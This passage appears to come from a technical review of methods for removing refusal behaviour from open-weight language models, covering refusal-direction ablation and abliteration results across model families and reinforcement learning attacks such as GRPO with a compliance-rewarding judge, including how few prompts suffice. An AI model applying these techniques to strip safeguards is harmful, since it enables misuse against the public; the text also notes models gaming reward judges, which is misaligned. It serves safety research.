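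They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given N vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, the cone they span is

{ λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0 }

without the zero vector. In two dimensions, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane in which neither number is negative. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by removing 256 directions drawn at random from it, one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, particularly in smaller models.

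A cone of working directions does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because the directions might all affect the same one. Finding perpendicular directions does not prove it either. Deleting r̂ has no effect on the perpendicular direction in the two-dimensional example, but in a real model the deletion also changes the input to later layers, which are not linear. When the team deleted one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers.

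They therefore set a stricter condition, "representational independence". Two directions meet it if deleting either one doesn't change how closely the activations at each layer align with the other. Several refusal directions nearly met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together steadily raised the ASR, and deleting four or more raised it above the ASR from deleting the single direction given by the difference between averages. This is the paper's best evidence for separate mechanisms, but it is weakened because the search trained every direction towards the same target answers, which the team had produced by deleting the original refusal direction.

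Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, also argue for several directions but reject the requirement that they be perpendicular. They divided the activations on harmful requests into local clusters and subtracted the harmless average from the centre of each. Many of the resulting directions were similar to one another, and the team sees them as parts of one curved region. Removing between two and seven of them gave a higher ASR than removing one in all eight models:

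| Model | One direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.1% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B with an added defence | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The request at (5, 4) in the earlier example suggests why removing extra directions can help. Removing only the difference between the averages leaves the variation among harmful requests, so the model may still recognize some of them. In Llama 2 7B, removing seven directions cut this variation, measured as the average distance from the centre of the group, from 5.85 to 1.25.

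The comparison somewhat favours removing several directions, because Piras and colleagues used a judge to search many combinations for the most successful one but chose the single direction by a simpler rule. Their single-direction attack also had a 0% success rate on Llama 2 7B with its system prompt, whereas Arditi and colleagues reported 22.6%. The single-direction result evidently depends on details of how researchers find the direction.

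Two papers from 2026 support a modified form of the original claim. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including declining to help with crimes, to guess at incomplete questions and to attempt tasks that a model cannot perform. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same proportion. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

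Deleting a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues deleted the direction they had computed from safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals broadly.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied how many dimensions are needed to control refusal in two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They counted refusal as one-dimensional if a single direction was enough both to cause and to stop it, and further directions added little. By this definition, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in both models, and several different directions worked about equally well. Refusal of harmless questions, which they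 obtained by instructing the model to refuse everything, was not one-dimensional. Even with five dimensions, the edit either failed to stop these refusals or made the answers incoherent.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Wollschläger's cones indicate that a model can contain many directions whose removal stops refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues agree that the direction is not unique, but found that removing any good one is enough. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the only model that both Piras's team and Wang's team tested, Piras's team reached an attack success rate of 88% by removing a single direction. The single-direction account is harder to reconcile with the results on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, where the same procedure left most refusals in place.

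Part of the dispute concerns what the direction represents. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal a few tokens later. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. An average over harmful and harmless requests may mix the two directions.

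The geometry may also depend on how the developer trained the model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that the refusal direction partly aligns with the changes in activations caused by training a model on refusals. If most refusals in the training data begin with the same few words, as they did for Llama 2, training pushes the activations in much the same direction each time. The paper found that more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and make an edit that removes only one less effective. If so, developers may be able to increase the number of directions.

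### Whether newer models are harder to edit

Since 2024, developers of abliteration software have refined the edit. Some versions adjust the direction so that removing it affects harmless requests less, or restore the original scale of the weights, and others remove several directions. A more recent method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), uses no refusal direction. It adjusts each selected matrix until its outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones, while keeping the latter unchanged. ARA's developer reported that methods based on a direction increasingly fail on the latest models.

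Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested that report in November on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. Young edited every model with ARA and three direction-based methods (four for the smallest pair). All methods had the same search budget and the same limit on how far they could shift the model's first-token predictions on harmless prompts. A judge model, WildGuard, counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused. Of these prompts, 44 exactly or nearly matched prompts in the dataset used for the search, and Young reports results with and without them. The table gives the change in refusal rate from the older release to the newer one, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the newer model refused more.

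| Older and newer release | Before any edit | After direction-based removal | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based removal, the newer models retained between about 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors. Young concluded that whether removal had become harder depended on the model pair, the method and the limits on the search.

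The OLMo pair fits the developer's report best. Its two models refused almost equally often before editing, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals under every direction-based method. After one of these methods, the older model refused 3.6% of prompts and the newer one refused 65.0%. After ARA, the newer model refused only 10.8%. In three other pairs, the newer model already refused more before any edit, which accounts for most or all of its apparent resistance to direction-based removal.

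The increase for Gemma depended on the test prompts. Young had compiled 200 of the 972 prompts, all requests for malicious code. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model refused these 49.3 points more often than the older one, but it refused the public benchmark prompts 6.8 points less often. One edit of Gemma-4-31B left the model refusing as often as before, but ARA reduced its refusals to 0.6%. An auditor who tried only the failed method would have judged the model highly resistant.

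A difference in architecture could also make a newer model seem more resistant. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the output of each edited matrix before adding it to the stream. In the two-dimensional example, doubling the second number would turn (0.16, −0.12) into (0.16, −0.24), which again has a part along r̂. Young corrected one of the methods for this and found fewer refusals in all four models, but most of the gap between the two OLMo models remained. Young suggests that more varied refusal openings in the newer model's training might explain the rest, but did not measure this.

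The study's main weakness is that the search involves chance, and Young ran it only once for each method on the eight larger models. On the smallest pair, a second run changed the refusal rate in all ten combinations of model and method, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. It also reduced the ARA difference in the last row of the table from 14.2 points to zero. If the larger models vary as much between runs, only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal clearly exceeds chance under both of Young's estimates of that variation.

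Keyword counts are unreliable for a different reason. The software that Young used looks for stock refusal phrases near the start of each answer and keeps the edit with the fewest refusals by this count. For individual models, the count differed from WildGuard's by 7.0 points on average, but the differences went in both directions, so the averages over all 42 edited models were only 0.5 points apart. When applied to the full answer, keywords overcounted refusals by 8.4 points, mainly because edited models often comply and then add a disclaimer. A search guided by keywords can therefore select the wrong edit. No human checked the labels, so the study cannot establish whether the keywords or WildGuard is right when they disagree.

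A model can also stop refusing without giving harmful help. A second classifier judged about 75% of the larger edited models' answers to be harmful, among those that WildGuard did not count as refusals. The limit on first-token changes did not guarantee that a model kept its abilities. The corrected edit stayed within that limit on Gemma-4-31B but lowered the model's scores on five capability benchmarks by an average of 21.4 points.

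Abliteration can remove more refusals than Young's edits did. The best of those edits left Qwen3.8-27B refusing 14.0% of the prompts and Olmo-3.1-32B refusing 10.8%. In copies that other people had edited and published, the rates were 1.4% and 0.7%. These published copies had average scores on the capability benchmarks within one point of the original models' scores.

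## How GRPO with a judge reward trains a model to comply

GRP-Oblit trains a model on its own answers to a harmful request, using a judge's scores. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from research on mathematics.

### The algorithm

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. It then makes answers more or less probable depending on whether they earn more or less than predicted. GRPO drops the second model and instead compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

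One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G, to a prompt x. These are the rollouts, and they differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A reward function gives each answer a score, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

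4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with positive advantages become more probable and answers with negative ones less probable. The next round starts with new answers from the adjusted model.

Apart from one safeguard, the quantity that step 4 tries to increase is

J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ − β KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is the adjusted model's probability for token t of that answer, divided by the token's probability when the model wrote the answer. Every token in an answer has the same advantage because the reward function scores only the whole answer.

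The safeguard, called clipping, removes the incentive to move ρ far from 1 in a single round. *DAPO* (2025), a revision of GRPO by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that clipping mostly holds back improbable tokens. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012 before the incentive disappears, while a probability of 0.9 can rise almost to 1. A rare way of starting an answer may therefore need many rounds to become common.

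The last term of the formula holds the model near a reference version, usually the model as it was before training, and β sets how strongly. Shao and colleagues estimate the KL divergence from the tokens that the model actually writes. For each one they compute

p_ref/p_θ − log(p_ref/p_θ) − 1

This is zero if both versions give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. It is about 0.19 if the trained model makes the token twice as probable as the original did, and about 0.31 if it makes the token half as probable.

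### What developers use it for

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on about 144,000 math questions. Its score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek later trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO, and the method spread widely.

Developers also use GRPO for safety training. *SafeGRPO* (2025) applies it to a model that takes images and text as input, with one reward for recognizing unsafe content and another for responding to it safely. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, sets out the same objective, including the KL term.

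The formula doesn't depend on what the scores measure, so the reward can favor correct math answers or refusals. Russinovich and colleagues keep the algorithm but use a judge that gives high scores to answers that follow the request, violate the usual safety policies and go into detail. Refusals therefore score low, and the model learns to comply.

The KL term, which penalises departures from the original model, is more useful here than in some reasoning work. *DAPO* drops it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Russinovich and colleagues include it because someone removing safety training wants to change one behaviour and keep the rest. However, the term also penalises the intended change, since the original model refuses, so the reward for complying has to outweigh that penalty.

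### A worked example

Suppose that a safety-trained model writes eight answers to a harmful request. Seven are plain refusals and score 0. The eighth hedges but gives some of what the request asked for, and it scores 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean is 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.05. The standard deviation is

√((7 × 0.05² + 0.35²) ÷ 8) = √0.0175 ≈ 0.132

so the advantages are

refusals: (0 − 0.05) ÷ 0.132 ≈ −0.38

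partial answer: (0.4 − 0.05) ÷ 0.132 ≈ +2.65

The eight advantages always add up to zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that raising one answer's advantage therefore has to lower the others'.

In this example, the advantages would still have been −0.38 and +2.65 if the eighth answer had scored 1.0 or 0.1, because the standard deviation would have changed in proportion. A half-hearted answer among refusals is therefore reinforced as strongly as a complete one would be. This helps training get started, but a small error by the judge can also have a large effect when the other scores are equal.

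The group average against which each answer is judged also rises as the model changes. If seven answers in a later round score 0.4 and one scores 0.8, the advantages are again −0.38 and +2.65. An answer scoring 0.4, which training strongly reinforced in the first round, is now below average. The model can therefore move from partial to full compliance in small steps, without anyone showing it a fully compliant answer.

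### When every answer gets the same score

If all eight answers score 0, or all eight score 1, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The group then affects the model's training only through the KL term.

*Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of this for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, all G scores are equal with probability

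p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a model that almost always refuses, the second term dominates. The table applies the formula to groups of eight.

| Chance that one answer complies | Chance that a group gives a learning signal | Average number of groups until the first signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 2 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1,250 |

Equal scores are common even in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a run on math problems with groups of eight and found that 58.77% of 16,882 training steps had no variation in reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. To avoid this, *DAPO* discards groups with equal scores and samples more until the batch is full.

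GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces by itself, so it can teach a model to comply only if the model already does so occasionally, at least in part. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a model's existing safety training as an "exploration filter" for this reason. If a model refused fully in every sampled answer, GRPO could not teach it to comply, but SFT still could, because SFT supplies the compliant answer.

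Two things make the condition easier to meet in practice. If the judge gives graded scores, two cautious answers may score differently before any answer fully complies. Safety training also tends to be shallow, as Qi and colleagues found. If a model's refusal depends mostly on the first few words of the answer, one unlikely opening may be enough to produce a compliant answer.

Developers face the same limit when they use GRPO to make a model safer. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that for difficult harmful prompts the relative signal can vanish, and training then doesn't push the model towards safer behaviour.

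### How close this is to supervised fine-tuning

The standard GRPO formula learns from both signs of advantage. In the worked example, it would raise the probability of the partial answer and lower the probability of the seven refusals. The loss that Russinovich and colleagues state in their paper uses only the above-average answers. Without the KL term, and for one prompt, it is

loss(θ) = −(1/G) Σ Aᵢ log p_θ(oᵢ | x), added up over answers with Aᵢ > 0

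In the example only one answer qualifies, and the loss becomes

−(2.65 ÷ 8) × log p_θ(o₈ | x) ≈ −0.33 log p_θ(o₈ | x)

This is the SFT loss for one example, multiplied by about a third. The refusals become less probable only because the model's probabilities must sum to 1. The stated method therefore amounts to weighted SFT on the model's own best-scoring answers, with new answers each round.

Shao and colleagues had already put SFT and GRPO into one framework. In both, the gradient is a weighted sum of ∇log p_θ over the tokens in the training answers. The weight is always 1 in SFT. In rejection sampling, which trains only on a model's own correct answers, it is 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. In GRPO it is the advantage plus a contribution from the KL term. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) makes the same comparison for rewards of 0 or 1, where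 the successful rollouts take the place of an expert's answers.

Several groups have tested how much this likeness matters in practice, all on tasks with checkable answers. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen math model only on its own correct answers, sampling new ones as it improved. The model averaged 56.1% on three math benchmarks, compared with 56.3% when trained with GRPO. This method improved the model faster than GRPO at first, but it also reduced the variety of the model's answers more quickly, and GRPO eventually overtook it.

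Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL in Name Only?* that, under common assumptions about how the reward applies to tokens, GRPO is a form of repeated SFT on filtered answers. In their experiments, a version of this SFT that raised the probability of correct answers and lowered that of wrong ones brought Qwen3-8B to 91.5% on GSM8K, compared with 92.1% for GRPO. Training on correct answers alone usually came close to GRPO too. One exception was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, on which it brought one small Qwen model to 53.6%, compared with 71.4% for GRPO.

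Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a larger gap on a counting task. GRPO beat SFT on the model's own correct answers by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points, even though Chaudhry tuned only the SFT runs. The SFT answers were all sampled once from the original model, before training. When Chaudhry sampled new answers in three rounds, SFT recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on one set of prompts. So part of GRPO's lead on this task comes from learning from newly sampled answers, which Microsoft's method also does. The rest could come from sampling more often or from learning from failures, though Microsoft's loss as stated does not use failures.

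Microsoft's experiments may have used negative advantages as well as positive ones. Russinovich and colleagues call their loss "DAPO" and attribute it to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, where it stands for Direct Advantage Policy Optimization. That method trains on individual reasoning steps collected beforehand, rather than on whole answers. It minimizes the squared difference between the change in each step's log-probability and the step's advantage, so it learns from advantages of either sign. The unrelated *DAPO* from ByteDance and Tsinghua also uses both positive and negative advantages. Neither loss matches the formula in the Microsoft paper. If the team trained with either kind of loss, the training also directly lowered the probability of refusals and resembled SFT less than the formula suggests.

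GRPO trains the model on its own answers. In SFT, a supplied answer may differ from the model's own writing in vocabulary, format and length, and the loss pushes the model to imitate all of these. The model already assigns fairly high probability to most of the tokens in its own answers. In a compliant answer, the improbable tokens are likely to be the few at points where the model would usually have refused. Less probable tokens produce larger gradients, so much of the training should act on those few tokens. This might help the model keep its utility.

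### What "unlabeled" means

The Microsoft paper's title calls the training prompt "unlabeled". In machine learning, a label is usually the correct output for a training input, which GRP-Oblit does not need. Shao and colleagues use the word the same way when they describe reinforcement learning data as unlabeled questions together with the model's own answers.

SFT trains a model to reproduce the answers in a dataset. In GRPO with a judge reward, the model writes its own answers, the judge scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The supervision therefore comes from the reward instead of from example answers. It still depends on people, who decide what the judge should favour, and on the judge's own training, which taught it to recognize a harmful or detailed answer.

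An experiment by Chaudhry shows that what a model learns from GRPO depends on the reward as well as the prompts. Chaudhry trained one model three times on the same 100 prompts with the same GRPO settings and changed only the reward. The original model answered 67.3% of the test problems correctly. Rewarding correct answers raised this to 78.7%, rewarding any answer in the right format lowered it to 63.7%, and random rewards lowered it to 47.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

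This dependence is a weakness because, as Shao and colleagues point out, such algorithms rely fully on the reward, even though no reward is always reliable. If a judge gives a high score to an answer that sounds harmful but contains nothing useful, training reinforces that answer as it would a useful one. Russinovich and colleagues therefore adapted their judge to make it harder to exploit. They also measured the results with separate benchmarks, since a rising reward during training could mean only that the model had learned to exploit the judge.

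Although the training prompt is called "unlabeled", someone has to pick one that the model would normally refuse, which takes the same knowledge as labelling a request harmful. Russinovich and colleagues contrast their method, GRP-Oblit, with abliteration and TwinBreak, which they describe as requiring labelled harmful examples. Those two methods need requests sorted into harmful and harmless, but like GRP-Oblit, they need no answers. GRP-Oblit needs fewer requests and no harmless ones, but it requires a judge and a training run.

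### How much supervision one prompt provides

GRP-Oblit-1 trains on the same prompt over repeated passes. Each pass produces new answers because sampling is random and the weights have changed since the last pass. In a hypothetical run of 100 groups with eight answers each, the judge would score 800 answers to that one prompt.

Those 800 scores give the model less feedback than 800 SFT examples would, because a written answer specifies hundreds of tokens and a score is one number for the whole answer. If every answer in a group gets the same score, those scores provide no training signal. The model therefore receives more feedback than the number of prompts suggests, but less than the number of scored answers does.

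The variety of answers may also keep the model from memorizing one text, as it could in SFT on a single example. The answers to the prompt keep changing, and the high-scoring ones have compliance in common. Xiong and colleagues found that training only on above-average answers reduces variety over time, so this protection could weaken in a long training run.

Feedback this sparse is enough only when the model can already do what the reward favours. Shao and colleagues had their model answer each question several times, before and after GRPO. After training, the model's most frequent answer was correct more often, but the share of questions with at least one correct attempt did not increase. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made correct answers more frequent without improving the model's fundamental abilities. Chaudhry also found that GRPO raised the accuracy of a single random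 attempt, from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%, but with 64 attempts the original model solved 98% of the problems, slightly more than the trained models did.

Training on one example had already worked in mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training on a single problem could improve a model's reasoning as much as training on thousands, and attributed this to ability that the base model already had. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) then showed that the effect depends on that ability. One example brought Qwen2.5-7B to 65.2% on a math benchmark, compared with 71.0% after training on the full dataset. But one example hardly helped on logic puzzles that the tested models were poor at.

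Refusal is a favourable case by this standard because safety training usually leaves a model's abilities intact, so GRPO only has to make the model answer harmful requests more often.

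## Reinforcement learning attacks published before February 2026

Other researchers had removed safety training with reinforcement learning before Microsoft did. Between September 2024 and October 2025, at least five papers described experiments that rewarded safety-trained models for unsafe answers. Two of them compared the result with supervised fine-tuning on the same requests.

### The first experiments

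In September 2024, Rosati, Edkins and colleagues posted *Evaluating Defences Against Unsafe Feedback in RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of safety training in which a model learns to write answers that people prefer. The paper studies what happens when the feedback favours unsafe answers. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) credits it with first exploring harmful reinforcement learning and showing that it can be even more destructive than harmful SFT. Rosati's team also tested defences built against harmful SFT, and reinforcement learning readily bypassed them, according to *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

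The methods in that study included PPO, which GRPO is based on, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Like SFT, it therefore needs supplied answers.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, May 2025) is mainly about a defence, but it starts with the GRPO attack that the defence has to withstand. A reward model scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 10 (detailed harmful content), and GRPO trained the attacked model to raise that score. Cao tested three models on requests about biochemical hazards and cybercrime. The table gives the undefended models' average harmfulness score as training went on.

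| Training steps | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 8.9 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 |

In the abstract, Cao reports a rise from 0–2 to 7–9 within 50 steps. This matches the results for Llama and Ministral, but Qwen was still at 2.5 after 50 steps and took up to 200 to pass 7.

Cao also published one model's answers to a single request at four points in training. At the first step, the model refused and scored 0. At step 10, it still declined but added some harmless tips, and scored 2. By step 20, it was complying and scored 9. GRPO's group average makes this gradual shift from partial to full compliance possible.

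Cao's claim that one to five prompts were enough is the most relevant to Microsoft's result and was published nine months before GRP-Oblit, but the evidence for it is weak. Cao reports no separate result for a single prompt, does not test whether the change spread to other kinds of harm, and includes no benchmark of ordinary abilities. The scores also come from the same reward function that guided the training, which the model may have learned to exploit. One of the printed answers gives reason to suspect this. After 185 steps, an undefended model answered a chemistry request with repetitive text that barely makes sense, and Cao presents it as an example of increasingly detailed harmful content. Cao also calls reinforcement learning fundamentally more dangerous than SFT, but ran no SFT attack for comparison.

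### OpenAI's test of its own model

Developers often test how reliably an open-weight model refuses harmful requests before they release it. This provides little evidence of what the model could do after someone retrained it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

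The researchers first removed the model's refusals by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Wallace and colleagues needed a model without refusals for their other experiments, and they describe this stage in only one paragraph. They deliberately shared few details and did not report which algorithm or how many prompts they used. They also assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, so the experiment does not show that the method is cheap. Still, the model's own developer ran the experiment, and the model was several times larger than any that Microsoft later tested.

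On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that removed refusals and included biology tasks and web browsing, it scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains across their biology tests partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater ability. The retrained models still performed below OpenAI's o3 overall, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

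### SFT and GRPO with the same computing resources

Feng and colleagues posted *Token Buncher* in August 2025 and published it at CCS, a computer security conference, in November 2026. The figures here come from the conference version. The paper proposes a defence against harmful reinforcement learning, but first examines whether reinforcement learning is worse than SFT.

The team compared SFT and GRPO by attacking three models with each method, using the same 4,000 harmful requests and the same hardware for similar lengths of time. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, SFT took about 45 minutes and GRPO about 50. The SFT data also included an answer to each request. In GRPO, the model wrote its own answers, and a small reward model trained on safe and unsafe answers scored them.

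The results of SFT depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, so the team ran it at three common rates. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The two middle columns show the share of answers to each set of harmful requests that a safety classifier judged unsafe, and the last three show scores on ordinary benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

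| Attack | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 5.8% | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 |
| SFT, low rate | 22.8% | 30.0% | 87.6 | 70.8 | 57.1 |
| SFT, middle rate | 38.3% | 65.5% | 33.2 | 61.0 | 49.6 |
| SFT, high rate | 44.0% | 68.1% | 49.4 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO | 45.0% | 78.6% | 89.2 | 72.4 | 57.1 |

At the low rate, SFT preserved the model's abilities but left most of its refusals intact. At the middle rate, it removed many more refusals, but the GSM8K score fell from 89.4 to 33.2. GRPO produced the most unsafe answers and barely lowered the model's scores on the three benchmarks.

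GRPO's lead over the high-rate SFT run in unsafe answers was only one point on HarmBench but more than ten on StrongREJECT. These figures come from a safety classifier, which could also count useless text as unsafe, but a larger judge model rated GRPO's answers the most harmful for all three models on both sets of requests.

Ministral 8B lost less capability under SFT. At the low rate, 69.0% of its answers on StrongREJECT were unsafe, and its GSM8K score did not fall, though it lost four points on MMLU-Pro. GRPO still did better, with 83.7% unsafe answers and a loss of about one point on MMLU-Pro. The team repeated the comparison with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. Under LoRA, SFT caused less forgetting but also less learning, and the trade-off between the two remained.

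Damage to a model's abilities also limits the harm it can do once it complies. Feng and colleagues rewrote questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge so that each stated a malicious purpose. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.0% of them correctly before any attack. It answered 52.1% correctly after SFT at the middle rate but only 11.8% after SFT at the high rate, even though the high-rate model gave more unsafe answers. After GRPO, it answered 65.3% correctly.

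### Sixty-four prompts, and then ten

Liu and colleagues posted *HarmRLVR* in October 2025, and it appeared in 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. "RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually means rewards based on something a program can check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. The name fits this study only loosely, because the reward came from a general-purpose language model that rated how fully each answer met the harmful request. That model was a judge in the sense used for GRP-Oblit.

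The team trained five models with GRPO on 64 harmful prompts from 16 categories, without any answers. They also trained the same models by SFT on the same prompts, with answers from a model that did not refuse. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses from 1 to 5 on AdvBench and on a set of 300 harmful instructions, and only a 5 counted as a success. "Accuracy" in the table is the average score on GSM8K and two text classification tests.

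| Model | ASR before | ASR after SFT | ASR after GRPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.8% | 84.3% | 96.9% | 78.3 | 66.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6% | 87.2% | 97.8% | 81.0 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5% | 79.6% | 94.8% | 87.9 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0% | 84.5% | 96.5% | 74.3 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
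| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 89.7% | 94.1% | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.9 |

GRPO reached an average ASR of 96.01%, compared with about 85% for SFT. Part of this gap arises because ASR counts only responses with the top grade. On Llama-3-8B, ASR was 84.28% after SFT and 96.86% after GRPO, but the average grades were much closer, at 4.81 and 4.96. Liu and colleagues observed that models trained by SFT often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer, which could keep them from getting the top grade. After GRPO, the models treated harmful requests as routine questions.

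The other attacks the team tried on Llama-3-8B did worse. Four jailbreak methods had success rates between 18.7% and 70.0%. DPO reached only 42.41%, because the model learned to repeat the harmful request without adding much substance.

Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, was the hardest to unalign. With the standard version of the training, its ASR was 69.7% when it reasoned before answering and 91.5% when it did not, so reasoning first gave it some protection. The team reached the 94.1% in the table by changing the method for this model.

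The choice of judge mattered less. Replacing the judge with a different model lowered the ASR on Llama-3-8B from 96.86% to 93.68%. Liu and colleagues also left out the KL term, which Microsoft kept. When they added it back to the loss, the ASR was still 94.07%.

The team then varied the number of training prompts. These results are for Llama-3-8B:

| Prompts without answers | ASR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89.10% |
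| 20 | 91.40% |
| 43 | 93.87% |
| 64 | 96.86% |
| 314 | 98.15% |

Reducing the training set from 64 prompts to ten, the smallest number tested, lowered the attack's score by less than eight points. Ten prompts without answers still did better than SFT on 64 prompts with answers. These results show that a small set of prompts can be enough when nobody supplies the answers, but not that GRPO generally needs fewer prompts than SFT. Xie and colleagues did better still with SFT on ten harmful examples, though they used different models and a different grader.

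### How much damage SFT does

In both comparisons, GRPO removed more refusals than SFT, but the results conflict on how SFT affects a model's other abilities. The conflict is clearest for Qwen2.5-7B, which both teams tested. Feng and colleagues found that its GSM8K score fell by 56 points after SFT at the middle rate. In Liu's experiment, its average accuracy fell by 0.2 points after SFT. GSM8K is one of the three scores in that average, so a 56-point fall would have lowered the average by almost 19 points unless the other two scores had risen sharply.

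The training data may account for much of the difference. Feng's team trained on 4,000 requests with answers from an existing collection, while Liu's used 64 requests with answers written by a modern chat model. More answers in an unfamiliar style give the model more to imitate besides compliance, so the model might, for example, stop working through math problems step by step. Neither team tested this explanation. The number of examples cannot be the only cause, because the same 64 examples lowered the scores of the two Llama chat models by 12 to 14 points but left both Qwen models intact.

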